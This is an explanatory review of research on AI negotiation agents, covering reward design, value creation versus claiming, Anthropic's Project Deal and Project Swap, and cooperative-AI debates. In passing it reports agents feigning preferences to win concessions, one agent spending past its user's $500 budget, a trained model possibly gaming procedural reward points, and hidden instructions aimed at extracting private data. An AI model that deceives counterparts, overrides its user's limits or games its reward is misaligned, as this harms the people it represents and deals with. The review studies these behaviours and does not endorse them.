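Factors other than model size could explain part of the trend with size. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each combination of size and learning rate once, so a second run might give a different split. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and the larger models used more computing power per step. The researchers chose the split by type of term after seeing the main results, and they describe it as exploratory.

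The table leaves out failed talks, which matter for the smallest seller. At the lower rate, it reached a deal in 90.9 percent of talks, down from 93.9 percent, but its score in completed deals rose, and the two effects cancelled out. If failed talks count as zero for both sides, the pair's average total fell from about 1.09 to 1.07.

### Opening with most of the contract

Training changed how the larger sellers opened negotiations. Before training, sellers usually started with general conversation, and even the 31B model named a specific term in only 26 percent of its first messages. After training at the higher rate, the 12B model did so 77 percent of the time and the 31B model almost always. On average they named more than six terms at once, about 70 percent of the contract.

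These ambitious packages would have given the 12B and 31B sellers scores of 0.741 and 0.757 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged. The final deals scored about 0.13 lower, so the sellers made real concessions, but from a high starting point. This fits the evidence that untrained agents' deals follow the first offer.

Package offers can also help create value, as the human experiments suggested. The 31B seller at the higher rate finished in 7.3 turns on average, compared with 10.7 at the lower rate, and 54 percent of its closing messages named the concession it was trading. Opening with a package offer could therefore have helped with both integrative and distributive bargaining.

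The openings may not have caused the gains. The 4.5B seller improved most at the higher rate, yet it named terms in only 21 percent of its first messages. To find out, researchers would have to fix the opening and let the rest of the negotiation vary.

### Practising against the wrong opponent

An extra experiment trained the 2.3B model at ten times the lower learning rate. It went badly, even though the seller's overall score rose by 0.050. The seller gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the models it had practised with, but nothing detectable against Claude Sonnet 5. Joint welfare in completed deals didn't change, so the seller's whole gain in those deals came from buyers. When talks failed, the seller had typically repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns.

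Lewis and colleagues' agents learned much the same habit by practising with an imitator. If a buyer never learns, a trick that works on it once will keep working. Real buyers can switch suppliers or train their own agents. If they did, some of the gains measured against fixed buyers would probably disappear, as they do in theory when both sides learn to shade their offers.

The gains also carried over poorly to a new subject. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training, and only two of the eight sellers trained at the two main rates clearly improved at selling cars. Each seller was tested on only 128 car negotiations, so the test could easily have missed small gains.

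### Holding out and closing

A reward also has to assign a value to ending without a deal, and a penalty like Tabacof and Joglekar's makes holding out less attractive. Their larger sellers closed nearly every deal both before and after training.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to bargain over a single price, and set the value of a failed negotiation at zero. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then practised against GPT-4.1 for a reward that combined their share of the surplus with points for using the negotiating tools correctly and making consistent offers.

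Imitation taught the models to hold out for better prices. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B seller's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 33 to 61 percent. The 14B seller's share also rose, but its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 percent. Even with a 68 percent share, the highest that trained sellers reached in any price range, the 14B seller would have captured only about a third of the available surplus on average once failed negotiations are counted, compared with 38 percent before training.

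Reinforcement learning reversed this. The 14B seller closed 99 percent of deals, and its share returned to 40 percent. In price-only bargaining, this was a sensible trade for that seller. It accepted a smaller share but created much more value, losing far fewer worthwhile deals and raising its average gain.

Bergemann and colleagues say the reward pushed models to close deals. It was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the models had no clear reason to avoid bad deals. In scenarios where no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller made loss-making deals 4 percent of the time before training, 0.5 percent after imitation training, and 4 percent after reinforcement learning.

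That explanation doesn't fully account for the 8B buyer's results. Imitation raised its share from 22 to 41 percent and its deal rate from 54 to 70 percent, but reinforcement learning then cut its share to 20 percent. At that share, it would have earned less than it did after imitation even if it had closed every deal, which shouldn't happen when training rewards surplus. The training may have worked badly for that model, or the model may have learned to earn points for correct procedure at the expense of bargaining.

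### Choosing whom to sell to

A seller can create value in a price-only negotiation if it has several possible buyers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sell one item to any of three buyers with secret budgets. It could send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer. Its reward was:

reward = (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

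No sale earned zero, and breaking a rule, such as by offering to sell below cost, earned −1.

In one test, a stroller accessory cost the seller $18.75, and the three buyers could pay at most $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, respectively. A sale to the second buyer would create $7.08 of surplus, and a sale to the third $19.62. The trained seller quoted the list price to all three buyers, saw which one raised its offer, and sold to the third for $32.50. The seller gained $13.75 and the buyer gained $5.87. Looking for the highest price also led the seller to the buyer who valued the item most.

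In the main test, training raised the deal rate from 36 to 83 percent. When it made a sale, the trained seller captured 70 percent of the gap between cost and list price, up from 5 percent, and chose the buyer with the largest budget 99.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort contacted nearly every buyer but chose the best one only 38 percent of the time.

In the first 12 of 72 training steps, the seller learned not to sell at a loss. Until about step 30, it mostly learned to create value by closing more deals, at prices barely above cost. After that, it began to claim more value by charging higher prices and to create more by finding the best buyer, and these two abilities improved together.

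Liu and colleagues then tested the seller with five buyers and less predictable budgets and opening offers. It still earned more than any other model, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. But it sold the item only 71 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.1, so most of the sales it missed must have been possible. The researchers call this approach "strategic selectivity". It benefited the seller on average, but each lost sale left both the seller and a willing buyer with nothing. The study doesn't report buyers' gains, so it can't show whether finding better buyers made up for these losses.

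A trained seller has fewer ways to create value when there is only one buyer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter agent captured more than twice as much surplus as leading models in two-party bargaining. Any part of such a gain that doesn't come from closing more deals must come out of the other side's share.

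### A reward based on people's preferences

Profit isn't the only way to score one side. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* scores a buyer by adding three measures, with weights fitted to people's judgments of which of two negotiations was better:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is how far the price is below the buyer's limit, as a fraction of the gap between that limit and the seller's cost. Negotiation power is how far the price falls from the seller's opening offer towards cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted.

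The formula predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, but it has no term for the seller's gain. A lower price raises both of the first two measures, so the formula counts the same concession twice. Only the third measure rewards something that could improve the deal without taking money from the seller.

Even so, training on conversations that people preferred mainly helped a buyer reach agreement. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to imitate those conversations. When several products were available, the model's score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65 to 93 percent. Failed talks appear to count as zero, which would put the score per completed deal at about 1.51 before training and 1.57 after. Almost all the improvement would then come from closing more deals, even though the score measures only how well the buyer does.

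### Paying an agent for both sides' results

The rewards in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains agents in several negotiation games, also mostly depend on the agent's own price, share or points. Without a comparison between such a reward and one for joint welfare, it is hard to say how much of the claiming the reward causes. It can't be the only cause, because Tabacof and Joglekar's learning rate changed how much buyers lost while the reward stayed the same. But the likely effects of a different reward are easy to work out. A designer could use:

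reward = own score + w × other side's score

With w at zero, the agent cares only about itself, so in the two-issue example it would prefer the hard bargain (85 points for itself and 35 for the other side) to the logrolled deal (70 each). Once w is above 15/35, or about 0.43, it would prefer the logrolled deal. An agent can therefore put its own side first and still have a reason not to destroy value.

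At w = 1 the reward is joint welfare, so it depends only on the total and not on who gets what. If a point is worth the same to both sides, giving away 10 points doesn't change the agent's reward. Few companies would want a seller like that. For instance, a reward for joint welfare would rank GPT-5.6-Terra above the 31B Gemma model trained at the lower rate, because Terra produced slightly more joint welfare as a seller (1.211 compared with 1.202), even though it kept only 0.505 for itself while Gemma kept 0.620.

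Rewarding the product of the two sides' gains, as in Nash's solution, would avoid this indifference, since an agent that gave everything away would earn zero. This reward also favours the logrolled deal over the hard bargain. But it would favour an even division over one that is better for the agent's user, so the designer would have to decide how much of the user's advantage to give up.

Either reward is easy to calculate in training, where a program knows both sides' true scores. In a real negotiation, the agent has to work out what the other side wants, partly from what that side says. Erdogan and colleagues' mediator, for instance, did well only when it had exact values. An agent whose reward includes the buyer's score also gives the buyer a reason to exaggerate. A buyer trained only for its own points could learn to pretend to want terms it doesn't, as Lewis and colleagues' agents did,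 and get a concession for giving them up.

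## Agents that trade on behalf of real people

In a benchmark, an agent starts with a table showing what every outcome is worth, but an agent working for a real person has to find out what that person wants, usually from a short conversation, and then find someone to trade with. In the most informative experiment so far, people represented by a stronger model made more deals and got better prices. The better prices came at other participants' expense, and some of the extra deals may have too. In a later experiment, agents lost value mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

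### An office market run by agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting anyone. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

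Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same people. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four.

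The random assignment is the main strength of the design. In an ordinary market, people with better agents might also own better things or have more money to spend. Here the researchers could compare the same person, or the same item, under both models:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
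| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. The evidence is therefore strong for the extra deals and reasonably good for the price effects, but the satisfaction result could easily be due to chance.

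### Better prices

The price effects are almost entirely value claiming. A seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gets the extra $2.68 from the buyer, and the total surplus from the sale stays the same.

The two estimates also nearly cancel out. If a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switched to Opus, the price would rise by about 23 cents. A stronger agent therefore helps a person get a better price mainly when the other side doesn't have one. The supply-contract game showed a similar pattern, with most of the advantage from upgrading one side disappearing once the other side upgraded too.

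The price effects are 12 or 13 percent of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic compares them with the median price of $12, which puts them at a fifth or more, but the mean is a fairer comparison because the effects are averages over cheap and expensive items.

Some individual differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The ruby's higher price may have come partly from a better alternative, since a seller with several bidders can refuse any one of them. The bidding also created value if it brought the ruby to the person who wanted it most.

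Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. The two averages cover different items, which probably explains much of the difference, so the same-item estimates are a better measure of the buyer model's effect.

Anthropic notes that even those estimates might overstate Opus's skill at haggling. The company assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

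### More deals, but perhaps not more trade

The additional deals look more like value creation. On average, each person took part in between five and six deals per market, so two more deals is a large increase.

But an item can be sold only once. If an Opus agent buys a lamp just before a Haiku agent would have, the Opus user gains a deal and the Haiku user loses one. This widens the gap between them by two deals, though the market makes no additional sale. The whole measured difference of 2.07 deals could arise this way if each Opus user took about one deal that would have gone to a Haiku user.

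The sales figures make this plausible. People listed about eight items each, so a 6.6-point increase in the chance of selling means roughly half an additional sale per person. The other one and a half additional deals would then be purchases, where agents compete for the same goods. Lower prices may have helped too, because an agent that pays less can buy more with $100.

A better test of value creation is whether markets with only strong agents produced more trade than mixed ones. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, and the other three averaged about 199. The second all-Opus market would have needed at least 205 deals for the all-Opus pair to match the mixed pair. These totals provide no evidence that replacing the weaker agents increased trade, though four markets are too few to rule it out. Fewer, well-matched deals can also be worth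 more than a larger number of poor ones.

For an individual user, a price advantage of about $2.50 on each of five deals comes to nearly $13. The two additional deals would be worth more than that only if the user gained more than about $6 from each. That is plausible for goods with an average price of $20, but the user's gain can't be determined from prices alone.

Not every completed deal makes both parties better off. One employee's agent inferred its user's taste so accurately that it bought the exact model of snowboard the user already owned, a purchase the user would probably not have made. Another agent arranged a free day with a colleague's dog, and the two employees went through with it. A fixed list of goods would have excluded this deal. It resembles Follett's open window more than a bargain over price, because the agents created value by offering something nobody had put up for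 sale.

### What people noticed

People with weaker agents didn't seem to realize it. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a balanced deal and either extreme meant a deal that heavily favoured one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. These averages don't prove that each deal was fair, since deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out. But there was no clear difference in satisfaction either.

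Anthropic also asked participants to rank their complete sets of purchases and sales from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the disadvantage was hard to see than that nobody noticed it.

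Survey participants saw the results of all four markets, which made it easier for them to notice when an agent had done poorly. A real user would see only one market and would not know what a better agent could have achieved. A person who sells a bike for $38 has no reason to suspect that the same buyer would have paid $65.

Asking for a tougher agent made little measurable difference. Some participants wanted their agents to be kind to colleagues, while others told them to open low and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the aggressive instructions. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the estimated advantage was about $1 and could have been chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also have been chance.

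This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Participants chose their own style, so people who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for the asking price also removes part of the effect of toughness, since opening high is a standard hardball tactic. In the MIT tournament, where people competed to write the best instructions, the instructions made a large difference. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

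The setting was also gentle, since the participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues using money from their employer. Both models came from Anthropic, and the supply-contract game suggests that differences between providers can matter as much as capability.

### Trading books without money

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then met on an open trading floor to pitch books, haggle and make deals, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check the agents' own rankings against what people really wanted.

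Barter makes it harder to separate the two skills. When two people each prefer the other's book, a swap makes both better off. But if several people want the same book, a more persuasive agent may get it for its user, while the others go without and receive no money in compensation. Rankings also can't be added up like dollars, because one person may value their first and second choices almost equally while another strongly prefers the first.

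The agents put pairs of books in the right order 61 percent of the time, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Guessing would get 50 percent, however. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

If agents were equally accurate on the trading floor, 39 of every 100 swaps that an agent considered an improvement would leave its user with a book the user liked less. Many of these losses might be small, because an agent is most likely to confuse books that its user likes about equally. Still, two agents can negotiate a swap flawlessly and leave both users worse off if they misjudge what those users like.

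That fits Anthropic's main conclusion that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. This missing information was about the agent's own side, whereas in the car and trading-game experiments researchers gave agents more information about the other side. Better bargaining can't replace it, and may only make an agent more successful at getting a book the person doesn't want.

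Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But agents instructed to be tough and unsparing got slightly better results, according to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their users' lists so that every participant would get one. This may well have increased the total benefit, since getting no book is probably worse than getting a third choice instead of a second, but the users whose agents gave way ended up with books they wanted less. Most people would probably approve of this in a summer book swap among colleagues, but they might object if an agent negotiating their salary made the same kind of concession.

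### Shopping with a weaker agent

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Pei and colleagues (not the PieArena team), also tested unequal agents, using simulated negotiations between AI buyers and sellers over consumer goods. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 percent more than they would have with equally matched agents, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

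The first figure is a percentage of the price and the second a percentage of the profit, which is usually far smaller, so they don't necessarily mean that a weak agent hurts sellers seven times as much as buyers. If a phone costs a shop $800 and sells for $1,000, losing 14 percent of the $200 profit means losing $28, or 2.8 percent of the price. The seller's figure is also a maximum, while the buyer's describes a general tendency. In both cases, the other side gains what the side with the weaker agent loses, if the sale would have happened anyway.

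Some agents made the more basic mistake of going over budget. In one negotiation, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone listed at $1,000. The agent secured a discount and bought the phone for $900.

Whether such a purchase destroys value depends on what the budget represented. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer and cost the shop $800 to supply, no worthwhile deal existed, and the purchase wasted $300 because the buyer lost $400 and the shop gained only $100. If the phone was worth $1,000 to the buyer, who had set the other $500 aside for rent, the sale created surplus by the usual measure but still spent money the buyer had ruled out spending. A benchmark that scored only the discount would have counted the purchase as a success in either case.

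In June 2025, Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that consumers should for now use shopping agents mainly to search for information, and that he would not trust one to negotiate his next car purchase. Current models are considerably more capable. That should reduce mistakes such as overspending, but it won't necessarily close the gap between people with strong agents and people with weak ones.

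An agent can also lose value before haggling starts if it considers too few offers. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for competing businesses. The strongest models came close to the best possible total welfare when the search system showed them the right businesses. But every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

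Here the first offer determines which seller the customer deals with, whereas in the anchoring that earlier experiments found, an opening number affected the final price. Suppose a meal is worth $30 to a customer, and one restaurant can make it for $20 and another for $12. Buying from the first creates $10 of surplus, and buying from the second creates $18. If the first restaurant replies sooner and the agent accepts its offer, $8 of surplus is lost, however well the agent negotiates the price.

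### Software that bargains with suppliers

Companies were using automated negotiators before language models became common. The best-known case is Walmart, which has used software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers its buyers had no time for. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by a Walmart executive, describes a pilot in Canada in which the software reached agreements with 64 percent of suppliers, against a target of 20 percent. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

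The savings and the later payments benefit Walmart and, on their own, would be value claiming. But the software could offer suppliers something in return, such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract. A small supplier may care a great deal about not losing a large customer overnight, while Walmart may give up little by promising notice, so this trade would be logrolling. Automation can also create value by making it cheap to hold talks that nobody would otherwise have held.

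The published results don't show how large these gains were, because they cover what Walmart got but not what the agreements were worth to suppliers. A supplier might sign because it likes the exchange or because it can't risk offending Walmart. The pilot also had no comparison group of similar suppliers negotiating with people, so the 1.5 percent improvement on the old terms doesn't show that the software bargains better than a human buyer. Because the software predates ChatGPT, its results are little help in predicting what happens as language models become more capable.

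### How hard an agent should push

By October 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should represent someone, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). The company reportedly wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网, so the details may be incomplete.

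Lawyers are a natural comparison because they owe loyalty to one side but must follow rules about how they treat the other. If an agent always sought the largest joint surplus, it would sometimes give away its user's money, as the cooperative book traders gave away better books. But if it pursued only its user's result, it would have reason to bluff, or to exploit a weaker agent whose user would never find out.

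According to 凤凰网, Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Checking more often would address the problem that limited the book market, because users could reject a proposed swap if the agent had misjudged a book. It would also take up some of the time people hope to save by delegating. Anthropic let its agents in Project Deal act entirely on their own, but said it did not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

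Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical of the agents they deal with, without becoming paranoid. Too little suspicion leaves an agent open to lies and to hidden instructions meant to make it reveal private information. But an agent that believes nothing the other side says about its priorities will miss some trades that would help both.

The company had also explored giving agents a document, signed by the user, that confirms the task and the rules the agent must follow. This could limit mistakes like the $900 phone if the agent obeys it. If the other side could read the document too, it might also change the bargaining. A signed limit of $500 would be the kind of visible, binding instruction Schelling described, and a seller who could profitably accept $500 would have a reason to stop asking for more. Users would then have an incentive to sign limits below the most they were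 willing to pay, and some worthwhile sales would fail.

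## Whether bargaining skill favours cooperative agents

A company can decide how hard its own agents bargain. Researchers who want AI systems in general to cooperate can also try to speed up the development of particular skills, ideally ones that help agents seeking joint gains more than they help agents that exploit people. Bargaining skill seems like a good candidate because good bargainers find agreements that others miss, but many of the same abilities also help an agent take more from the other side.

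### Skills with two uses

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They also described how that research could do harm. A group that cooperates better may do so at the expense of outsiders. Some cooperative skills also help with coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Cooperation often depends on punishment and competition, so it may be hard to train an agent in one without the others.

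Dafoe and colleagues still think that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. One of their reasons is that gains in cooperative skill add up when everyone makes them, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about as evenly matched as before.

This is only partly right for bargaining. In the supply-contract game, most of the advantage from upgrading one side's model disappeared once the other side upgraded. But when both of Chatterjee and Samuelson's traders learn to shade their prices, both end up worse off than if they had stayed honest. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works best for skills that only transfer wealth.

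Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between AI systems, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers the dangers of being able to make binding commitments. If whoever commits first gets the better deal, each agent has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other, and the two may commit to incompatible demands. Schelling's two parties who bargain by letter have the same problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an introductory course, includes this "commitment race" as an exercise.

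Clifton and Sammy Martin later gave a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), on what they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They wanted the foundation, which funds research in the field, to favour skills that reliably raise social welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use. According to the foundation's course, nobody yet has a clear answer about what this would involve in practice.

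### The case for bargaining skill

An argument that bargaining skill qualifies needs three premises:

- Better bargainers produce larger joint gains.
- Both parties receive part of those gains.
- The skill can spread without giving some people more power to exploit others.

There is fairly good evidence that more skilled negotiators achieve larger joint gains. Stronger models wasted less of the surplus at all three companies in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and more able pairs of students wrote better leases. The main exceptions are some strong models that missed trades by demanding too much when they knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other side.

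Two studies of a related kind of game are less encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and *Not a Monolith* (2026) compared cooperative and aggressive strategies from eight language models in a social dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do well by cooperating. With the default prompt, the aggressive strategies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max earned only 43 percent as much as its cooperative ones. When the model was prompted to refine its strategies, the figure was 82 percent. Refinement narrowed the gap for all eight models, so extra skill seems to have helped the aggressive strategies more, the opposite of what Clifton and Martin hoped. However, a refined strategy may earn more because it has become less aggressive. GLM-5.1's refined aggressive strategies behaved much like its cooperative ones.

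Whether both parties gain depends on how much the surplus grows. If a better agent raises its share from 50 to 60 percent, the other side's share falls to 40 percent, so the surplus must grow by a quarter (50 ÷ 40 = 1.25) for the other side to break even. Often the surplus can't grow that much. Even the baseline models in the supply-contract game captured 91 percent of the maximum surplus, so perfect bargaining could add only about 10 percent. The other side would then lose if the better agent's share rose above about 54.5 percent.

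This premise therefore often fails when only one side improves. In Project Deal, stronger agents got better prices at other participants' expense, and Tabacof and Joglekar's larger trained sellers gained mostly or partly at their buyers' expense. The premise holds up better when both sides improve together, as they did when both upgraded to GPT-5.2.

Bargaining skill may also spread unevenly. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) define the title term as differences in power and opportunity that arise because some people have better agents than others. They think agents could widen existing gaps or, under the right conditions, narrow them. A tenant who now faces a property company's lawyers alone might gain more from a cheap, competent agent than the company would.

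Equally skilled agents could still have unequal power, because some of what a party can claim comes from its alternatives. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models playing a board game agreed to pay each other points for help. On some boards, only one player depended on the other. When the independent player made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. On boards where both players needed each other, those who applied deadline pressure came out only 1.3 points ahead. The players chose their own tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the gains, but giving both players the same model clearly did not remove the independent player's leverage.

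### Taking the skill apart

The case that bargaining skill favours cooperative agents is strongest for logrolling, because both parties can gain from the trade. *Iterative Policy Optimization* gives an example that shows both this gain and the limits of logrolling. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, each gets 6 points, but if they swap these items, neither gets any points from them.

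The balls are worth the same to both agents, so no trade can create value from them. The agents can take one each and finish at 8–8, or the first can hold out for both and finish at 10–6, but the total is 16 either way. Even great skill at logrolling doesn't determine whether an agent will split the balls or hold out for both.

Learning the other side's priorities is more clearly dual-use. Once the first agent knows how much the second wants the hat, it can propose the trade or refuse to give up the hat unless it also gets both balls. Agents have used such knowledge in both ways. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car experiment, who had a ranking of the buyers' priorities, seem mainly to have accommodated them, while GPT-6 Sol used exact values to demand more.

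Avoiding an impasse benefits both parties whenever a worthwhile deal exists, but it may depend as much on agents' aims as on their skill. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Two agents with aggressive aims agreed 32 percent of the time, while two that aimed at fairness agreed 99 percent of the time, usually in the first round. If failed talks were worth nothing, the aggressive pair's deals would have to be about three times as valuable to match the fair pair's average result. Knowledge of traffic didn't always help agents agree. When only the agent for human-driven vehicles aimed at fairness, removing that knowledge from the agents raised the agreement rate from 55 to 70 percent.

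*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can find a fair compromise may still prefer to hold out. An agent that simply gives in will also avoid every impasse, but its user will get a worse deal.

Of the bargaining skills, anchoring seems the least likely to favour cooperative agents. An extreme opening price mostly moves money to the party that names it, and when people negotiate, it also makes impasse more likely. A developer who wanted to help cooperative agents would have little reason to teach anchoring, except perhaps as part of a package offer that reveals what each side cares about.

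Resisting anchors is different because it can protect joint gains as well as one party's share. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models repeatedly divided shared resources. In 339 rounds they settled on an allocation that was workable but not the best available, and in 29 percent of these cases they repeated it in the next round. Agents also tended to make explicit proposals in their first message, before either knew what the other needed. In the opening round, the pair followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly. An agent that questioned the first proposal could have helped both sides.

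More capable models may not automatically have this resistance. Takenami and colleagues found that two reasoning models were harder to anchor than other buyers, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that biases persist in frontier models and occur alongside one model exploiting another.

### Claiming in self-defence

An agent that can create value but not claim any is easy to exploit. In one example from *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests how well 17 models represent a user under pressure, an agent asked for $165 to settle its client's dispute, but added that she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The other side paid $145, so the agent reached a deal, but only on the worst terms its client would accept.

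Some skill at claiming value is therefore defensive. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested a trained buyer against sellers that begged, insulted it or refused nearly every offer. The buyer kept a positive surplus against all three. Against the insulting sellers, it captured more than three times as much surplus as the best general-purpose models. In one of the other two tests, GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing even with high reasoning effort.

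Defensive skill can also help people other than the agent's owner. If begging and insults stop working, sellers have less reason to build agents that use them. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) used 1,049 games to separate the influence of the agent asking for something from that of the agent holding it, and the holder had more influence. So a company worried about its refund budget might do better to choose and train its refund agent than to filter the messages that agent receives.

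Training an agent to resist hard bargainers can also make it take more from fair opponents. Suppose an untrained agent gets $50 of a $100 surplus from a fair opponent and $15 from a hard bargainer. One kind of training raises its share against the hard bargainer to $45 and leaves its share against the fair opponent at $50. Another kind has the same effect against the hard bargainer but also raises the agent's share against the fair opponent to $70. The two trained agents would get the same result in a test with only hard bargainers, so a developer who wants the first kind has to test against fair opponents as well.

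### When agents disagree about what is fair

One objection to relying on skill is that two highly skilled agents may still fail to agree because they have different ideas of a fair split. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this with a game in which two players must choose the same option to get anything:

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
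|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants the largest total will choose B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. A player who wants the worse-off party to do as well as possible will choose S. Under Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, B and S tie at 4, and tossing a coin between them is better because the average gains of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5. All three rules are reasonable and impartial, but two players who follow different rules can end up with nothing. The two-issue logrolling example avoids this problem because it is symmetric, so all three rules lead to 70/70.

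Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents separately and then paired them. Agents did slightly worse with strangers trained on the same idea of fairness than with their training partners, and much worse with strangers trained on a different one. The agents knew each other's payoffs, so private information did not cause the failures. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that one side may see an outcome as exploitation while the other sees it as fair, even if all payoffs are public.

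A skilled agent might learn to recognize the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept several rules of fairness. Such an agent may switch rules when its partner follows a different one from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But a first player willing to accept either rule will get 2 instead of 4 from a partner who insists on equality. That is still better than nothing, though it gives every partner a reason to insist. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability as fundamental.

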